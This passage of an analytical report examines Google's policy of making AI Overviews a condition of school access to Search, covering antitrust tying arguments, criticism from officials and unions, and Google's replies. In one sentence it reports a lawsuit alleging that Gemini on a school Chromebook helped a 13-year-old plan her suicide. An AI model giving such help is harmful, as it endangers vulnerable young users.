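A price of zero would not necessarily defeat the tying claim. Microsoft made no separate charge for Internet Explorer, and the D.C. Circuit still treated its place in Windows as an antitrust problem. Mehta found a monopoly in search services that the public uses for free. But computer makers paid for Windows, whereas a school pays nothing for either half of the supposed tie. The school's lawyers would probably have to argue that pupils give Google something other than money, such as data about their searches. That would be a new kind of tying case, which courts tend to treat warily.

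Finding a competitor that loses from the arrangement is a bigger difficulty. The law against tying is meant to protect competition in the market for the second product. In Hyde's case, the Supreme Court wrote that a tie does not harm that competition when buyers would not have bought the second product from anyone else. Los Angeles has a moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI, so the district would have turned away a rival's product too. If Google makes AI Overviews a condition of Search, no rival loses a sale for the pupils under the moratorium. Districts that object most clearly to Google's policy may therefore have the weakest tying claims.

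A high school that welcomes AI but prefers another company's tutor would have a better case. Its pupils would see Google's AI every time they searched, and might never open the tutor their teachers had chosen. The company that makes the tutor could also complain. Chegg, which sells homework help, is an obvious example, although its actual lawsuit focused on its content and lost traffic. Any such plaintiff would have to show that it lost pupils because of the tie, while Google would argue that those pupils preferred its AI.

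Without explicitly accusing Google of tying, Khan wrote that the announcement "highlights the danger of allowing an unregulated monopolist to control an essential service". This is an argument for regulation more than for a lawsuit. Mehta came to a related conclusion about publishers. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) reports that he acknowledged their financial troubles but held that antitrust law was no substitute for legislation on the economic effects of new technology. A legislature could require an off switch for schools without deciding whether Search and AI are one product or two.

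## How Google answered its critics

By 28 October, two senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had questioned Google about AI in schools and asked it to explain its research, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026). Google announced its policy on Search six days later, and most of the criticism since then has been about Search.

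Google has answered some critics in posts on X and others through reporters, and referred some questions to its original blog post. It does not seem to have changed the policy. Semblen's *Google ties student Search access to AI tools* (2026), a timeline of news coverage updated on 2 December, lists no change.

### 3 November: Mamdani and the post on X

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". He added that no corporation should be able to "dictate how we teach our children", and that schools do not exist to raise Big Tech's profits. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) dates Mamdani's post to Wednesday 4 November, but *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (CBS News, 2026) had already reported the accusation on Tuesday afternoon.

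Google posted on X that same afternoon, about an hour and a half after the mayor, judging by the post numbers, which X assigns in order of time. Google said administrators could turn on Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search separately, and called this "more choice, not less". In a passage quoted by LA School Report, it acknowledged "concern about students using AI to shortcut schoolwork". It said schools had asked for control and that it was making the changes "to address the feedback we've heard from educators in recent months".

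Mamdani had not made a specific request, but his complaint implies that a school should be able to refuse AI and keep Search. Google's post does not offer that option, because Search still comes with AI.

Whether schools have more choice depends on the starting point. Administrators could already turn Search and Gemini on and off separately before November, so the new policy gives them few new combinations, apart from whatever Guided Learning adds to Search. It does not remove any either, because Google had never given schools a switch for AI Overviews. "Not less" is therefore fair as a comparison with October 2026. Mamdani's complaint makes more sense as a comparison with early 2024, when a school could turn on Search and get links without AI summaries. A school that refuses generative AI now has to give up Search entirely.

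### A clarification without a change

Google's post corrected the impression, given by some early reports, that a school had to accept all of Google's AI to keep Search. Some critics had responded to that version. Bot Mutiny's *Google K-12 Plan Tying Search to AI Opt-In Draws Backlash, TechCrunch Reports* (2026) quotes Blumenthal as writing that Google was "more concerned with forcing Gemini into schools than enabling students to succeed". Google has a good answer to him, at least about the chatbot, because a school can use Search without ever turning on the Gemini app.

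Senator Bernie Sanders called the plan "extortion" and wrote that Google was threatening to cut off Search if schools stopped pupils from using AI. Google's clarification addresses his objection less well, because a school that bans all generative AI still loses Search.

Melinda Person, president of the teachers' union New York State United Teachers, wrote that Google "doesn't get to hold school districts hostage". Google posted its clarification later that day, according to the local news site FingerLakes1.com in *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026). The site warned against calling the post a complete retreat, because the AI in Search was staying. Google itself told the technology site Ars Technica that it had not changed the policy.

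The misunderstanding persisted. On 9 November, CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026) described Google as blocking Search on accounts without "apps such as Google Classroom", although schools can use Classroom without AI. On 20 November, Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions, reported in *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026) that American schools had to adopt Google's AI to keep both its search engine and its education services. The report also relayed a more accurate complaint from American unions, that the policy undermined democratic decisions about education.

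Google could fairly object to both descriptions of its policy. But it had not stated plainly in its announcement that Search would come only with AI, which was what schools most needed to know. Jodi Carreon, a parent in Southern California who runs the group Schools Beyond Screens, told NPR that she was excited when she first read that schools could turn off AI features. She then learned that they would lose Search if they did.

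In the continuing dispute over the Gemini chatbot, parents in North Carolina sued Google on 4 November, alleging that Gemini, running on a school-issued Chromebook, had helped their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide.

### The question of motive

Three days after the clarification, Rogelberg reported in Fortune that educational technology specialists could not see what pupils would gain from the policy. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, guessed that Google was trying to get as many people as possible to use AI. He could see a business reason for this but no educational one. Jose Antonio Bowen, a former president of Goucher College, suggested that Google also reduced its internal costs by integrating AI into its products. This explanation is less sinister and fits Phillips's claim about integration fairly well, since one version of Search should be cheaper to run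 than two.

Rogelberg also recalled an internal Google presentation from November 2020 about winning future customers at school. "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life," it read. Josh Golin of Fairplay similarly accused Google of seeking "lifetime brand loyalty". When the presentation became public, a Google spokesperson replied that the documents "mischaracterized our work".

In that reply, Google did not dispute the wording of its internal presentation. But companies often hope that young users will stay with them, and a remark from 2020 is weak evidence of why Google made a decision about AI in 2026. Google gave a different motive in its post on X, saying that educators had asked for control. Many had, and Google changed the default in response. Those requests do not explain the part of the policy that caused the dispute, because Google has not named any educators who asked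 it to make AI a condition of Search.

### 9 November: Markey's letter

Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and told the company to reverse the policy. He wrote that Google was "recklessly forcing AI on schools and treating kids like collateral damage", according to Semblen. CBS News reported his complaint that schools were in an "impossible position".

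According to EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026), which draws on the CBS report, Markey also asked whether Google would let schools turn off AI features and chatbots without blocking Search. He requested any research or testing on the safety of Google's AI tools and their effects on pupils' mental health.

Google did not immediately respond when CBS asked about the letter, but an Alphabet spokesperson told CBS that the company could not provide Search to schools without its AI services because those services had become integrated into the product. It is unclear whether the spokesperson was answering Markey or repeating the company's general position, but the statement ruled out the switch Markey had requested.

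Markey had asked whether Google would offer the switch, but the spokesperson addressed whether it could. If Google cannot separate Search and AI, it cannot offer the switch, but the spokesperson did little more than restate Phillips's phrase "deeply integrated." The spokesperson did not explain why Google could offer the public a Web filter without AI Overviews but not give schools a version they could lock. Readers saw only a paraphrase of the spokesperson's claim, as they had with the strongest versions of Phillips's, so the exact wording may have been more cautious.

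Google could meet Markey's request for research more easily, since it would not have to redesign anything. When Common Sense Media published its tests of Search in July, Google replied that its own testing had produced better answers. Markey could reasonably ask to see those tests. Google's trial in Sierra Leone would help him less, because its main result concerns maths scores and he asked about safety and mental health.

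No written answer to Markey seems to have been reported by 2 December. Google may have replied privately, or it may need more than a few weeks to assemble research for him. But Markey cannot compel an answer on his own, and schools have to decide about Search early in 2027, so a later answer will be of little help to them.

### 13 November: the reply to NPR

When NPR asked for comment, Google referred to its announcement of 3 November and did not respond to questions about the antitrust cases. In the announcement, Google said its goal was to give the people who run schools "control and confidence" in using AI.

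Google wrote that sentence before the backlash began, so it could not have been a response to the critics. The sentence also describes control over how a school uses AI. A principal who wants Gemini only for older pupils may well get that control, but the sentence offers nothing to one who wants Google's links without any generative AI.

On the same day, at the Los Angeles school board's AI committee, Kelly Gonez accused Google of holding districts hostage. Merod also quotes her summarizing Google's message to districts that had restricted AI as "Well, no, you have to", which she called "simply not acceptable".

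Taken literally, Gonez's summary is wrong, because Google will let Los Angeles leave all its AI off, and the district can look for another search engine. But Gonez wanted Google to accept the district's restriction and let it keep Search, and none of Google's replies offers that. Person used the word "hostage" before Google's clarification, and Gonez used it ten days afterwards. The clarification dealt with the Gemini app, while Los Angeles was mainly worried about the AI inside Search.

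### Hank Thiele and the damage to trust

Hank Thiele's criticism of Google's policy is harder for the company to dismiss than that of people who oppose classroom technology, who were always likely to dislike the policy. Thiele is the superintendent of an Illinois high school district, and he wants it to be among the first to work out how pupils should use AI. NPR reports that he has worked with Google Classroom for almost two decades, but Classroom dates only from 2014, so this presumably refers to Google's school software more generally. He says the company has always been a great partner.

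Thiele told NPR that the announcement "may have caused a lot of damage" to the trust Google had earned from schools. He thought Google had bungled its message and should have told schools, "Our bad." He also disliked what he called the "AI or nothing" approach, though he expected the company to listen to feedback.

His criticism is partly about communication and partly about the policy. Google could have avoided some of the anger by saying on the first morning that schools could refuse Gemini and keep Search, but could not remove the AI from Search. Fewer people would then have thought they had to accept the chatbot. The post on X supplied most of that explanation within hours, but the dispute continued, so poor communication cannot have been the whole problem.

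An apology might have helped with schools like Thiele's, which want to work with Google and felt it had given them an ultimatum. It would have made little practical difference to Los Angeles without a change to Search.

The damage to trust also affects how schools judge Google's other promises. The company has asked them to wait for details of the new settings and to believe that Guided Learning will not just give pupils the answers. A superintendent who trusts Google may be willing to turn Search on and see how it works, but one who remembers the Gemini tab that appeared in August, and has now read about Search, may want to test everything first. Thiele's remarks are one man's opinion, and he said only that the damage "may" have happened, but they suggest that Google has made such caution more likely even among its supporters.

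### New York's warning

Students, teachers and parents protested across from a Google office in Chicago on 11 November, according to Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). Another protest followed the next day outside the company's New York headquarters, along with rallies in six other cities. A week later, the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some of Google's workers, objected to the company's bundling of AI tools with Search, Washenko (2026) reported in *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools*.

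New York City's schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, then said, "If Google doesn't reconsider their position, we will explore other search options." Semblen dates the remarks to 22 November and attributes them to Ynetnews. The same report named Los Angeles and Chicago as considering alternatives. On the day of Google's announcement, Gabriel Weinberg, the chief executive of the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, had offered to help educators set it up, according to EconoTimes.

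Samuels was taking up the option Phillips had offered, to do without Google Search. Google can hardly object to that in principle, but it may not have expected the country's largest school system to consider it seriously. If New York did leave, hundreds of thousands of pupils would use another company's search engine at school, which would give Google a better reason to build a links-only version than any senator's letter could.

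His warning was still mild, since exploring other options doesn't commit the city to anything. Google does not seem to have changed its position in response. On 27 November, Ortutay and colleagues of the Associated Press still reported that the company was threatening to cut schools' access to Search. Merod, writing in K-12 Dive on 1 December, described the same terms Google had announced four weeks earlier.

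### 1 December: Congress, the city council and the courts

Three House Democrats, Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal, led a group of 39 who asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Townhall's *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (2026) reports that they want the department to examine whether Google is using its search monopoly "to entrench its AI products". They asked the commission to look into unfair or deceptive practices and possible breaches of pupils' privacy. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) also says the request concerns both antitrust and pupils' safety.

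The three leaders wrote separately to Pichai. They told him to "allow students access to search without requiring AI capability", as Markey had demanded. They also asked what data Google's education tools collect, and how the company protects pupils from cognitive decline, emotional dependence and worse academic results.

Google's earlier replies already amount to a refusal of the demand about Search, but they don't address the questions about data and safeguards. Saying that AI is integrated into Search does not show lawmakers what information Google collects when a pupil uses it. If anything, the integration makes that question more important, because a school cannot use Search without accepting the AI's data practices.

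New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin and council member Shekar Krishnan also sent Google a letter, and Krishnan promised an oversight hearing "to get answers". A hearing could be more productive than another letter because council members could ask a Google representative whether the obstacle is technical, financial or legal, and follow up if the answer is only that Search and AI are integrated. But Google would need to send someone who knows how Search works and is free to discuss it.

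On the same day, parents from eight states filed a class action in federal court in Marshall, Texas. According to Semblen, they wanted a court order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products and asked for no money.

Google's argument about choice is strongest against the parents' demand. Markey wants schools to be able to refuse AI and keep Search, whereas the order the parents want would stop every school from using Gemini, including one that had chosen it carefully for older pupils. A district like Thiele's could object that the parents were taking the decision away from it, much as Gonez objected to Google. The order also might not give schools a links-only Search. Although a Gemini model writes AI Overviews, a court might not count Search as an education product, because Google offers it separately from its school software.

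### Four kinds of reply

Google gave four kinds of reply. Each is a reasonable answer to some question about the policy, but none gives schools the setting that Mamdani, Markey and Gonez had asked for in different ways.

| Kind of reply | Example | What it does answer | Criticism it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the default | Google refers NPR to its announcement | The complaint in August that Google gave pupils Gemini without asking schools first | Gonez's objection that a district must give up Search to keep AI off |
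| Pointing to separate controls | The post on X promises "more choice, not less" | The mistaken belief that schools must accept the Gemini app to keep Search | Mamdani's complaint about forced AI, as it applies to AI inside Search |
| Appealing to integration | An Alphabet spokesperson tells CBS that Google cannot offer Search without AI | Why Google has no links-only version, if the claim is true | Markey's demand for a switch, because Google has not explained what prevents one |
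| Not answering | Google does not respond to NPR's further questions | Nothing | NPR's question about the antitrust cases |

Two of these replies are in tension. Google points to separate controls to show that it designed the policy to give schools more say, but it appeals to integration to present the most disputed part of that policy as a technical limit it cannot change. These could both be true, since a company can offer every choice that its product allows. But then Google's engineers would have set the limits of a school's choice when they built AI into Search, and the company would owe schools an explanation of why it cannot change them.
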